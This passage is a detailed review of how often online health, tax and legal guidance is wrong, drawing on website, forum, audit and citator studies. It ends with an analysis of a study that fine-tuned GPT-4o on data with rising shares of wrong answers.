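Other studies also mix up incomplete and inaccurate information. According to Denniss and colleagues, 14 of the 47 accuracy studies in their review counted completeness as part of accuracy. In the review by Fappa and Micheli, websites on the gluten-free diet averaged 6.7 points out of 14 for content, but only 3.2 percent gave wrong information about which foods contain gluten.

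The pregnancy study by Sidnell and Nestel probably has the same problem. They also rated three themes separately, with these results:

| Theme | Accurate | Missing information | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods to avoid | 45% | 46% | 9% |
| Foods to eat | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| Supplements | 50% | 21% | 29% |

The inaccurate shares add up to 53 percent, so at most 53 percent of pages gave inaccurate advice on these themes, and fewer if some pages were wrong on more than one. The 80 percent of pages classed as mixed or inaccurate therefore seems to include many that only left something out.

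An omission on a web page is often harmless in pretraining data. Among thousands of pages about statins, some will include the warning about pregnancy. The risk is greater if the page's text becomes an example answer in supervised fine-tuning, for instance if a pregnant woman asks whether she can keep taking her statin and the answer covers only muscle pain.

### Why the rates differ so much

Health information is less accurate on some subjects than on others. Denniss and colleagues classed accuracy as poor in all four studies of weight-loss information and all three studies of supplement information. Many publishers on both subjects have something to sell. Accuracy can vary just as much within a medical specialty. In the kidney study, 69.3 percent of the websites that came up for "diet for CKD" (chronic kidney disease) gave accurate information, but 87.5 percent of the information on diets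 for polycystic kidney disease, an inherited form, was inaccurate.

The type of publisher has a less consistent effect. For COVID-19, Stern and colleagues found that government and health-care sites had fewer inaccuracies and pages by private individuals had more. News sites did badly in one study and well in another. In nutrition, organisations or universities had the most accurate information in five studies, but five others found no difference between publishers. Government sites were the most accurate in one nutrition study and the least accurate in another.

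In *Critical Analysis and Cross-Comparison Between English and Chinese Websites*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) scored websites about enlarged adenoids, swollen tissue behind the nose that can obstruct a child's breathing. English sites with government backing averaged 8.2 out of 15 for medical content, and commercial ones averaged 4.5. For Chinese sites found through Google, Yahoo and Bing, the averages were 5.4 and 4.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. A possible reason is that most of these Chinese government sites belonged to cities, counties and districts, which may have had no medical staff to write them. A filter that keeps only official domains would therefore work much better on the English pages than on the Chinese ones. Ranking by popularity would not help with either, because traffic had no significant correlation with the quality of the medical content.

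Many general corpora include Wikipedia. Its page on statins scored highest for accuracy among the 20 pages that Ling and colleagues checked, but it earned only 23 of the 40 marks. Denniss and colleagues found two studies of Wikipedia's nutrition content, and classed its accuracy as good in one and moderate in the other. These results suggest that Wikipedia is more accurate than the average health site, but they don't show what share of its articles or claims are wrong.

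The error rate that researchers find can depend heavily on their search terms. Kortum, Edwards and Richards-Kortum (2008), in *The Impact of Inaccurate Internet Health Information*, looked at the first 20 Google results for "vaccine danger" and the first 20 for "vaccine safety". They counted a page as inaccurate if it argued that vaccines are inherently dangerous, and found 18 inaccurate pages for "vaccine danger" and 4 for "vaccine safety". Their combined rate of 55 percent is the average of 90 percent and 20 percent, so a different pair of phrases would have produced a different number. Search engines have changed since 2008, but a developer who collects pages by searching for users' questions still risks collecting pages that share the assumptions in those questions.

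What counts as an error can depend on the reference standard. In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues compared the adenoid websites with clinical guidelines and medical reference works. On 14.8 percent of the 135 English sites, more than half of the information was inaccurate. This rate can't be compared with the 22.5 percent for statins because it leaves out sites where half or less of the information was wrong. The most inaccurate sites recommended homeopathic or herbal treatments.

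The Chinese sites had similar or slightly lower shares of such pages (11.5 percent in results from international search engines and 14.7 percent in results from mainland ones), but their average accuracy scores were lower than the English average. The researchers attribute the lower scores to traditional Chinese medicine, which many of the Chinese pages mention. They cite evidence that it can benefit patients, but scored it as inaccurate because no official guideline had adopted it. The guidelines may have been right to leave it out, but absence from a guideline is a weaker finding than proof that a claim is false, and the published rate combines the two.

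### Advice from other patients

Studies of forums usually judge individual replies, which are the closest unit to a training pair. Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, read six months of posts from 2016 on two parenting forums, BabyCenter and What to Expect, and checked each piece of advice against medical reference works. *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* covers two years of discussions among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* covers asthma, allergies and eczema.

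The table below shows their results. "Wrong" means advice that medical sources at least partly refuted on the parenting forums, advice inappropriate for most patients on the defibrillator board, and misleading comments in the Facebook group. "Right" means supported, appropriate and useful, respectively. The last column is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Forum | What the researchers judged | Wrong | Right | Wrong as a share of right plus wrong |
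|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyCenter | 74 replies with advice | 16% | 54% | 23% |
| What to Expect | 337 replies with advice | 6% | 47% | 12% |
| Defibrillator board | 82 pieces of advice | 24% | 50% | 33% |
| Danish Facebook group | 7,515 comments | 12% | 11% | 52% |

Much of the content on each forum was not clearly right or wrong. On the parenting forums, Farrell found no evidence for or against roughly a quarter of the advice, much of it about natural remedies. On the defibrillator board, 20 percent of the advice lacked the context needed to judge it, and another 6 percent was controversial. In the Danish group, 77 percent of comments contained neither useful information nor misinformation.

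The Danish study also reports that 52 percent of the comments urging someone to change their behaviour were inaccurate. The 12 and 52 percent are very probably the same bad comments divided by different totals, because 1,698 comments urged a change, almost exactly the number of useful and misleading comments combined.

The choice of total matters because filtering a forum for relevance can raise its error rate, even when the filter works as intended. A developer who trains on every comment in the group gets 12 percent misleading ones, along with a lot of sympathy and small talk. Most developers would want to keep only the comments with medical substance, and about half of those are misleading.

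Farrell concludes that the parenting forums are not a major source of misinformation. The figures partly support this, but their margins of error are wide. With only 74 replies, the 95 percent interval for BabyCenter runs from about 8 to 25 percent. One librarian made all the judgements, and the analysis left out advice on prevention, including vaccination, where false advice may be common. Farrell also observes that in most topics with refuted advice, other people gave supported advice, which helps a parent who reads the whole discussion but not a model trained only on the bad reply.

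Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, had eight doctors and nine laypeople rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The raters scored whole threads on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, for a total between 5 (best) and 25 (worst). Of 78 complete ratings, 25 were in the best band and three in the worst. A bad reply may have had little effect on the score if someone corrected it further down the thread. The researchers also picked the threads themselves rather than drawing them at random.

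The doctors often disagreed about the same text. One thread asked whether a five-month-old baby was too young for deliberate exposure to chickenpox. One doctor gave it a total of 10, in the best band, and another gave it 23, in the worst.

*Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles published between 2014 and 2023. It found more evidence of poor information than of good, but the articles' methods varied too much to give an average rate. Quality differed greatly by condition. Most of the advice on sickle cell disease was medically inaccurate. Most of the information on heart failure was of low quality, and some users confirmed each other's incorrect diagnoses. Groups for endometriosis had little misinformation. One study found that information about diabetes was of reasonable quality. This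 agrees with an older result, cited by Farrell, that 74 percent of the advice on a diabetes forum for retired people fully matched guidelines and 9 percent was inaccurate or potentially misleading.

Some forum studies report scores that can't be converted into error rates. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, four psychiatrists rated 25 posts from a Polish drug forum on reliability, safety and authenticity. The average score was 35.67 on a scale from 13 to 65. Because the total combines these qualities, a score like that could reflect either inaccurate information or unsafe advice.

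There is little evidence on how often Reddit's health forums are wrong, even though the site is an important data source. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, a study of the forum r/medical_advice, notes that few researchers have examined its content. An average for all of Reddit would probably hide large differences between communities. *Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment* found that scepticism about cholesterol that departs from guidelines was more common in dietary forums such as r/keto, while forums for particular conditions, such as r/HeartAttack, had more clinically relevant content. The study did not measure how many posts were wrong.

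### Doctors' replies and the datasets built from them

Developers of medical chat models often prefer sites where doctors answer, reasonably assuming that doctors make fewer mistakes than patients. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) tested such replies in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. On June 3, 2025, they collected the 50 newest health questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Four medical practitioners rated the replies on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. At least 45 percent of the ratings were negative for nine of the ten qualities.

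The practitioners also rated answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the same questions. The physicians' replies received a significantly higher share of negative ratings than the models' answers on accuracy and every other quality except the use of references.

The scoring method was severe, so the 45 percent figure should not be read as the share of replies that contained a medical error. Raters first imagined an expert's ideal reply, then started from the lowest rating and moved up only if the answer met the criteria for the next level. A correct two-line reply, which is often all that a busy volunteer writes, would lose marks for completeness, empathy and recognising uncertainty. Cornelisse and colleagues stress that they used the replies as examples of public answers, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance. They did not verify the credentials themselves, though Reddit's moderators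 had checked them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a "physician" tag as proof that an answer is good enough to train on.

No one seems to have published an error rate for the doctors' replies on HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, the two consultation sites that supplied ChatDoctor's data. People who use the data tend to treat the replies as correct. For instance, the benchmark *BRIDGE* has a model write the doctor's response and uses the real response as the expected output. ChatDoctor's developers did much the same in their own test.

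*Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (2023) presents a much larger collection, drawn from online consultations, encyclopedias and knowledge bases. Its ethics statement warns that doctors may make mistakes in online consultations, especially when patients give incomplete information, and that automatically extracting the question-answer pairs may add more errors. It also describes the data as too large for medical experts to check by hand. Experts could still estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If 10 percent of the answers were wrong, a sample of 400 would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

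The harder problem is that someone checking an old consultation cannot examine the patient. Song, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, avoided this problem by having ten people pose as patients. They presented fixed cases of hives or childhood diarrhoea to doctors on Chinese telemedicine platforms, in 594 interactions. Because the researchers wrote the cases, they knew what a good doctor should ask and advise. The method suits live services, but it cannot show how many of the replies already in a dataset are wrong.

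Duplicates can also distort an audit, because checking only unique answers would understate the weight of any wrong answer that a dataset repeats. *Medical Question Summarization with Entity-driven Contrastive Learning* (2023) removed duplicates from question-and-summary datasets drawn from the same two sites. This cut the iCliniq set by a third, from 31,064 samples to 20,696, while the HealthCareMagic set had only 523 duplicates among 226,395 samples. These datasets do not contain the doctors' replies, but they show that duplication can vary greatly between datasets of the same type.

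*SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports a large audit of medical training pairs. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties helped review 362,130 candidate pairs, each with a question, an answer and a written chain of reasoning. They kept 311,088. Among the pairs with complete scores, only 0.44 percent received the lowest mark for medical accuracy.

The 0.44 percent rate is far below any forum rate, but it may describe data that the reviewers had already cleaned. They dropped 14 percent of the candidates and revised 16 percent of the pairs they kept. Reviewers can reject or edit an answer for reasons other than error, but these figures together suggest that the raw material had more faults than 0.44 percent implies. The result also does not carry over to sites like HealthCareMagic, because ordinary forum replies rarely include a chain of reasoning. As with the statin websites, omissions were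 much more common than false statements. The physicians gave 5.4 percent of the pairs the lowest mark for completeness, twelve times the share for accuracy. They gave the other 94.6 percent the middle mark, so they considered none of the scored answers fully complete.

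## How often is legal and tax guidance wrong?

Errors in tax guidance are much better measured than errors in other legal guidance, mainly because governments test their own tax agencies. In the United States, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) have posed as taxpayers since at least 2001 to check whether Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff answer questions correctly. Most of these audits measure answers given in person or by phone. A model would learn from text, such as official publications and forum answers, so the audits are only a proxy for the error rate of a tax corpus. In other areas of law, researchers have studied forums, help sites and case databases but have rarely counted wrong answers.

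### Walk-in offices and phone lines

TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026) covers 91 unannounced visits that auditors made to IRS walk-in offices in 2025. Staff assisted them on 61 visits, and on 28 of those (46 percent) the answer was wrong. On each visit the auditor asked one of three questions, condensed here:

| Question | Visits with a wrong answer |
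|---|---|
| The IRS used my spouse's refund to pay an old tax debt. Can I get my share of our joint refund? | 20 |
| I bought a home last year and had to sell it to move for work. Do I owe tax on the sale? | 4 |
| Can I get a credit for my dependent's college tuition? | 4 |

The question about the refund accounts for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. Under tax law, someone in this position is an "injured spouse" and can file a form to claim their share. If the auditors asked the three questions about equally often, staff got this one wrong nearly every time and the other two about one time in five. The 46 percent error rate therefore mostly reflects poor knowledge of a single rule, and three other questions could have produced a very different rate.

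The auditors also chose the offices by judgement, partly based on where TIGTA had staff, so the result cannot be projected to all visits. The 46 percent also excludes 19 visits on which an employee, such as a greeter at the front desk, gave a brief answer that was incomplete or inaccurate. If those are included, employees gave faulty answers on 47 of 80 visits (59 percent).

An audit of IRS phone lines from the same month had a much better result. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone* (2026) examined a stratified random sample of 200 recorded calls, out of nearly 3.8 million. Employees gave inaccurate information in 14 of them (7 percent). If this were a simple random sample, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 4 to 11 percent. The auditors found fault with 52 calls in all, but mostly for long holds and lost connections,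 which don't matter for a text corpus.

### Why the two results differ so much

The main reason is probably the type of question. The phone audit covered five lines, which mostly handle questions about people's own accounts, such as a balance due, the status of a refund or identity theft. An employee can often read the answer from the taxpayer's record. The walk-in auditors asked about tax law, where the employee has to know or find a rule and apply it to the facts.

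Auditors who posed as taxpayers knew the right answer before the visit, but those who listened to recordings knew only what came up in the call. If an employee failed to ask about a decisive fact and the caller never mentioned it, an auditor listening to the recording might not have noticed that the answer was wrong, though TIGTA did catch some calls in which the employee asked too few questions. TIGTA also counted some transfers to the wrong department as inaccurate information, so fewer than 14 callers may have heard a false statement about their taxes.

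A Canadian audit suggests that the phone itself does not make answers more accurate. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors placed 167 calls to the tax agency between February and May 2025. On general questions that did not concern a particular account, they recorded these results:

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
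|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The Canadian auditors used the phone but asked general questions, and their results are closer to the American walk-in audit's than to the American phone audit's. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) notes that general enquiries make up only about 20 percent of the agency's calls. That is a fair defence of its service as a whole, but a tax corpus consists mainly of general questions and explanations, because nobody publishes the contents of taxpayers' accounts. The walk-in and Canadian audits therefore test more relevant material than the American phone audit, although the American phone audit has a better sample.

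None of these error rates applies directly to written guidance. The IRS requires walk-in staff to use the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, a program that takes them through a series of questions about the taxpayer's situation and then produces an answer. TIGTA's auditors saw that staff did not always open the program, so staff could be wrong 46 percent of the time even if the official text contained no errors. The audit could not have found a mistake in that text because it used the program as its reference standard.

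### When the answer depends on a missing fact

An older series of visits shows how employees came to give wrong answers. TIGTA's *Accuracy Rates Have Increased at Taxpayer Assistance Centers, but Improvement Is Needed* (2004) covers 411 questions that auditors asked in 104 offices in the first half of 2003. Staff answered 71 percent correctly. For each question, the auditors had memorized facts the employee might need, and they noted whether the employee asked for them. The middle row of this table is the totals minus the other two rows.

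| Follow-up questions from the employee | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All that the official instructions called for | 54 of 59 (92%) |
| All other cases | 230 of 323 (71%) |
| None | 9 of 29 (31%) |

The follow-up questions may not explain all of this difference, since careful employees are likely both to ask more and to know more. But a missing fact can lead to a wrong answer. In 29 of 48 conversations about the earned income tax credit, a payment for workers on low incomes, staff never asked whether the people involved had valid Social Security numbers. Under the rules of the time, a parent could lose the credit if a child did not have one.

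The same audit gives indirect evidence that the written guidance was better than the staff's memory. When employees used tax instructions, forms or publications, 76 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 43 percent when they did not. Even with the official text, 22 percent of their answers were wrong. The auditors did not separate mistakes in the text from mistakes in applying it, but their evidence on follow-up questions suggests that misapplication was the larger problem.

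Most training pairs don't allow for follow-up questions. The auditors' question about selling a home to move for work is one example. An owner usually has to have lived in a home for two years before the profit is tax-free, but someone who moves earlier for a job may be able to exclude part of it. Whether the seller owes tax depends on the size of the profit, how long they lived there and how far away the new job is. A training pair with only the question and the answer "no" is correct for some sellers and wrong for others. It also gives the model an example of answering without asking for these details.

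A tester who chooses questions that need no follow-up will find fewer errors. In the 2003 fiscal year, the IRS's own quality reviewers asked 1,239 questions in its walk-in offices. TIGTA found that 1,157 of them (93 percent) needed no follow-up, and told the reviewers to write harder questions.

The error rate also depends on how auditors classify non-answers. Between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, the share of correct answers rose from 53 to 71 percent, but the share of incorrect ones only fell from 27 to 25 percent. Most of the improvement came from banning staff from telling taxpayers to look up the answer in a publication, as they had done for 20 percent of the questions in 2002. The IRS objected to counting such referrals as failures. Without them and a few similar cases, its accuracy for 2003 would have been 74 percent.

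### The 2005 test of written answers

TIGTA came closest to testing a training corpus in 2005, when the IRS still answered tax questions by email. People submitted questions through the IRS website, and employees wrote back, often using ready-made passages from a database that included the agency's published answers to frequent questions. For TIGTA's *Electronic Tax Law Assistance Program Responses Are Timely and Generally Accurate* (2005), auditors anonymously sent 160 questions and received 157 replies. They judged 47 of the replies (30 percent) incorrect.

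The IRS had reported 86 percent accuracy for the same tax season, based on its own sample of replies. TIGTA published both sets of results by topic, and the largest topics are shown here, along with retirement accounts. The IRS total in this breakdown is 85 percent rather than 86.

| Topic | IRS sample | IRS: correct | TIGTA sample | TIGTA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business and self-employment | 135 | 97% | 26 | 77% |
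| Capital gains and home sales | 107 | 77% | 21 | 52% |
| Deductions | 54 | 89% | 26 | 81% |
| Filing status | 38 | 82% | 29 | 62% |
| Individual retirement accounts | 26 | 88% | 8 | 12% |
| All 12 topics | 460 | 85% | 157 | 70% |

TIGTA attributed the gap to differences in sampling method and sample size. Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap between random samples this large. The mix of topics does not explain the gap either, because applying TIGTA's accuracy rate for each topic to the IRS's mix gives an overall accuracy rate of 68 percent, even further from the IRS figure.

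The questions are the most likely reason TIGTA found a higher error rate than the IRS did. The IRS reviewed replies to real emails, while TIGTA reused questions from its walk-in tests wherever it could. Those tests were meant to show whether staff asked for missing facts, but an employee answering an email could not easily ask and had to guess. TIGTA says it scored the replies by the IRS's own method, so stricter marking is a less likely cause. For a developer, this means the error rate of a set of answers depends partly on how many questions leave out something important.

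Some correct replies show how to answer when facts are missing. One person had been a student without income in 2003, had too little tax withheld in 2004, and asked whether there would be a penalty. The employee listed about ten assumptions, including that the person was a US citizen all year and was neither a farmer nor a fisherman, and then wrote that no penalty was due. The reply is tedious to read, but it is a good training example because it contains both the conclusion and the conditions it depends on.

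The auditors were also generous in other ways about what counted as correct. Of the 110 correct replies, 38 gave the taxpayer enough information to work out the answer instead of saying yes or no. For example, a mother who had lived apart from her husband since May asked whether she could file as head of household, a status with lower tax rates. The reply explained the general rules, including those for widows, and left her to find the one that applied to her. A model trained on many answers like this could learn to recite rules instead of applying them, even though an audit of the training data would find no errors.

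The auditors marked some replies incorrect that were not false. The 47 failed replies include some that misapplied the law, some that left out necessary information and some that only named a publication. One person asked whether money inherited from a grandmother was taxable, and explained that her pension plan had paid it to her before she died. The employee replied that the grandmother owed the tax if she had received the money while alive, and that the heir owed it if the plan had paid the heir directly. The auditors marked this incorrect, although a careful reader could have found the answer because the question made clear which case applied. The 30 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of these replies that misstated the law. Much of the law has also changed since 2005.

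### Official text that simplifies or goes out of date

An official explanation can be wrong because it is too simple. In their 2004 report, the TIGTA auditors write that scholarship money is taxable only if it exceeds the cost of tuition, fees and books. This is correct for most students, but someone who is not studying for a degree owes tax on the whole scholarship, even if all of it was spent on tuition. A plain-language guide has to leave out some exceptions to remain readable, so it is wrong for the people those exceptions cover.

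No one seems to have published a rate for this kind of error in tax publications. The rate would be hard to measure because it depends on how rare an exception has to be before a guide may ignore it. A checker who compared every sentence with the statute would mark a large share of the sentences in any readable guide as wrong, while one who asked whether a typical taxpayer would end up with the right tax bill would mark far fewer.

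The same report contains a rule that has since changed. The auditors write that a taxpayer with a qualifying child can claim the earned income tax credit only if the child has a valid Social Security number. Since 2021, a parent whose child has no such number has been able to claim the smaller credit for workers without children. The report is still available in a public web archive, where a scraper could collect it along with current guidance. Its date is on the cover, but a question-answer pair made from one paragraph would probably omit the date.

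Government chatbots with prewritten answers are another source of official text. The IRS uses one to help people who owe taxes or have not filed a return. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its chat services. The auditors found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognize what the user had typed. These are counts of faults, and most seem to be gaps rather than false statements, so they cannot be used as an error rate.

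Canadian auditors checked answers from Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Charlie answered two of six questions accurately, while other public AI tools answered five of the six. Six questions are too few to say much about Charlie's usual accuracy.

### Legal forums and help sites

The broadest study of free legal advice online, Maggs's *Free Legal Advice on the Internet* (2006), compared discussion forums for about twenty legal systems, from Armenia to the United States. The answers ranged from "totally wrong to highly professional", and lawyers' answers tended to be considerably better than other people's. Maggs did not calculate an error rate. He judged quality only for the few legal systems he knew, and wrote that he had merely glanced at a few hundred of the tens of thousands of answers.

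Maggs published notes on seven consecutive posts from a Russian forum. One was not a question and another had no answer yet. Of the other five, two received good or excellent answers, one received a mixture of wrong and high-quality answers, one received "somewhat murky" answers, and one received answers that disagreed with each other. He considered the Russian forums the best he had seen. Five threads are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that even on a good forum a scraper would collect many answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

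Forum users can correct each other, as in the parenting forums described earlier. A British student asked how much it would cost to sue a client over an unpaid bill of £390. One user answered £30, and another replied that the fee was £50 and linked to the court's price list. A developer who turned each reply into a separate training pair would get one right answer and one wrong one, with nothing to show which was right.

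Splitting up a thread can also make a correct answer misleading. On a French forum, someone asked whether creditors could force the sale of a house that belonged half to his indebted mother and half to him and his two brothers. Another user asked whether the debts dated from before or after the father's death. The son replied that they all came after, and that his mother owed about €100,000 and had a pension of €1,200 a month. The other user then advised the family to agree to a sale, and explained that the creditors could take only the mother's share of the price. That advice relies on the son's reply. If a developer pairs the advice with the opening question alone, the model learns to give the same advice to people whose father left debts.

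Missing jurisdictions, a source of error described earlier, are common in American forums. Maggs notes that questions come from every state, usually with no indication of whose law applies. Anyone checking the answers has to either guess the state or mark them as impossible to judge, and the error rate will depend heavily on that choice.

Search engines can also lead people to the law of the wrong state. In *Does Googling Justice Work?*, Hagan and Al Haider (2023) examined Google's results for people seeking help with legal problems such as eviction and debt. The problems they found include low-quality information, pages for the wrong jurisdiction and a lack of links to government or legal aid sites. A page about another state's eviction law may be accurate, so a wrong-jurisdiction result is a fault in the search engine and doesn't show that the page is wrong. In a corpus, such a page becomes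 a source of error only if processing removes the name of the state.

Other research on legal help sites deals mostly with how people find and use them. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Research on Legal Help Online* lists studies of web traffic, usability and trust. One of them, by Margaret Hagan, found that commercial sites attract more visitors than court and public interest sites, and that they often offer incomplete information and charge for the rest. A scraper that collects only the free pages would get the incomplete version.

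No published study seems to report what share of answers is wrong on r/legaladvice, the Reddit forum in the Pile of Law, or on sites where lawyers answer the public's questions. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* gives error rates for the answers of AI legal research tools, not for the sources behind them. Developers therefore know less about the error rate of legal forums than about that of programming or health forums. The rate from a tax audit would be a poor substitute, because the people who answer on r/legaladvice are mostly volunteers with no official manual to follow.

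### Overruled cases

Courts sometimes overrule the older opinions that make up much of a legal corpus. American lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a commercial service whose editors read later decisions and label how each one treats the earlier case. The main citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. A developer who wanted to remove overruled cases from a corpus would probably start with these labels.

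To test how reliable the labels are, the law librarian Paul Hellyer collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had found that the later decision treated the earlier one negatively, by overruling, criticizing or limiting it. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that all three citators found negative treatment in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent.

Disagreement alone does not show which service was wrong, so Hellyer also read the opinions. He concluded that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. Some errors were very serious. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases, but every citator gave at least one of them a weaker label, and one citator did so for three. LLRX adds that one wrong label can lead to wrong labels for other cases.

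These rates do not apply to citations in general, because Hellyer's sample leaves out the many ordinary citations that all three services handled correctly, as well as any negative treatment that all three missed. Citators do better when the later court disapproves explicitly. For NJLLA's *Three citators*, a law librarian searched for the phrase "we disapprove" in New Jersey decisions and compiled 30 earlier cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. Shepard's flagged 29 of them. The search phrase made these cases easy to recognize, so the test probably shows Shepard's at its best.

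A case with a negative label can still be good law. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested language models on Hellyer's data. They left out the pairs on which reasonable experts might disagree, and obtained the text of the later case for 239 of the remaining 329. In 156 of the 239, the later court had only limited the earlier decision or "distinguished" it, meaning that it found the facts too different for the decision to apply. A distinguished case remains valid for its own kind of facts. In only 30 pairs, or 13 percent, had the later court overruled or otherwise invalidated the earlier decision, or recognized that another court had done so. In another ten, a citator had flagged a neutral citation as negative.

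A developer who deleted every flagged case would therefore delete mostly valid law. Even an overruled opinion may be wrong on only one point. Using a language model to sort the labels would help, but not enough. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, the model that did best on broad categories missed nine of the 30 invalidated precedents, although it was given the relevant paragraphs.

No one seems to have published the share of opinions in the Pile of Law or the Common Pile that later courts have overruled. That share can't be calculated from Hellyer's data because he started from cases with a negative flag. A count of overruled opinions would also miss those that became obsolete because a legislature changed the statute.

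A model could in principle learn during pretraining that a case has been overruled, but only if the corpus also contains the later opinion that overruled it. Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, for the 329 overruling cases and could not retrieve 90 of them. Some were missing from the collection, and others had only a LexisNexis citation that CourtListener could not match. A corpus built from a free collection can therefore include an overruled opinion without the decision that overruled it.

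## How much wrong data does it take to make a model worse in its own field?

In the most direct test, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers. The models gave clearly more bad answers in their own field only when at least half of the training examples were wrong. But in studies of code models, training on data with only about 5 percent flawed examples gave clearly worse results than training on cleaned data.

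### GPT-4o with 10 to 90 percent wrong answers

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned models in four fields: code, finance, health and law. Every training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were wrong. They built one series of sets with obvious errors for every field, and a second series with subtle errors for every field except code. Each fine-tuned model then answered new questions from its field, and a language model graded the answers as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous.

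The table shows the percentage of questions that received a poor or dangerous answer. "Original" is GPT-4o before fine-tuning, and the other column headings give the corruption level.

| Field and type of error | Original | 10% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 | 84 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 66 |
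| Health, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 55 | 75 |
| Health, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |
| Law, subtle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 |

When half the examples were obviously wrong, 8 to 10 percent of answers were bad, and the rate rose steeply as that share increased. In finance, health and law, the increase from 0 to 8 or more bad answers in 100 is unlikely to be chance. In code, the original model already failed on 4 questions, so the 10 failures with half the examples wrong could be chance, but the 29 with three quarters wrong could not.

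Subtle errors did no visible harm when they made up 50 percent of the training data, and at 75 percent they did much less harm than obvious ones. The grader may have missed some subtle errors in the models' answers, but it caught many, since it failed 66 to 85 percent of the answers from models trained on data that was 90 percent subtly wrong.

The temperature setting may also have hidden some damage. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step. Suppose a model has learned to start a careless answer with probability 0.25 and a careful one with probability 0.75. At temperature 0 it will always start the careful one, but a chatbot that samples tokens according to their probabilities will start the careless one a quarter of the time. A test with random sampling might therefore have found harm at lower corruption levels.

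The zeros in the table are also less certain than they look. The paper describes sets of 100 test questions, but the subtle-error models in finance and health have only about 50 grades each. A model with no bad answers in 50 could still have a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Ouyang and colleagues report training every model three times with different random seeds, but their tables give a single number for each condition, so readers cannot see how much the results varied.

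### Is 10 percent already too much?

The paper contradicts itself on this point. Its abstract reports that 10 to 25 percent wrong data "dramatically degrade domain performance", and its conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10 percent, but its results section calls the effects of the same amounts insignificant.

The published tables support the results section, but not the discussion section's statement that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose by an order of magnitude at 10 and 25 percent wrong data. At 10 percent, the six models for finance, health and law gave one poor answer and no dangerous ones to about 500 questions. At 25 percent, they gave one dangerous answer and no poor ones.

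The zeros in the "Alignment %" column of the same tables should almost certainly be 100. In every other row, the number equals 100 minus the percentage of poor and dangerous answers, and the zeros appear exactly where there were no such answers. They affect 13 of the 30 models in finance, health and law, including most of those with the cleanest training data, and so could make clean data look harmful.

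The best evidence for sharp harm at 10 percent is the share of answers graded excellent. These are the percentages for the models trained with obvious errors:

| Field | Original | 10% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Finance | 89 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Health | 92 | 42 | 44 | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| Law | 78 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

In finance, the share fell from 89 to 16 percent with 10 percent wrong data, and was 17 percent with 50 percent wrong data. The shares for law and code also changed little between 10 and 50 percent wrong data. If wrong answers had caused the initial fall, more of them should have lowered the share further.

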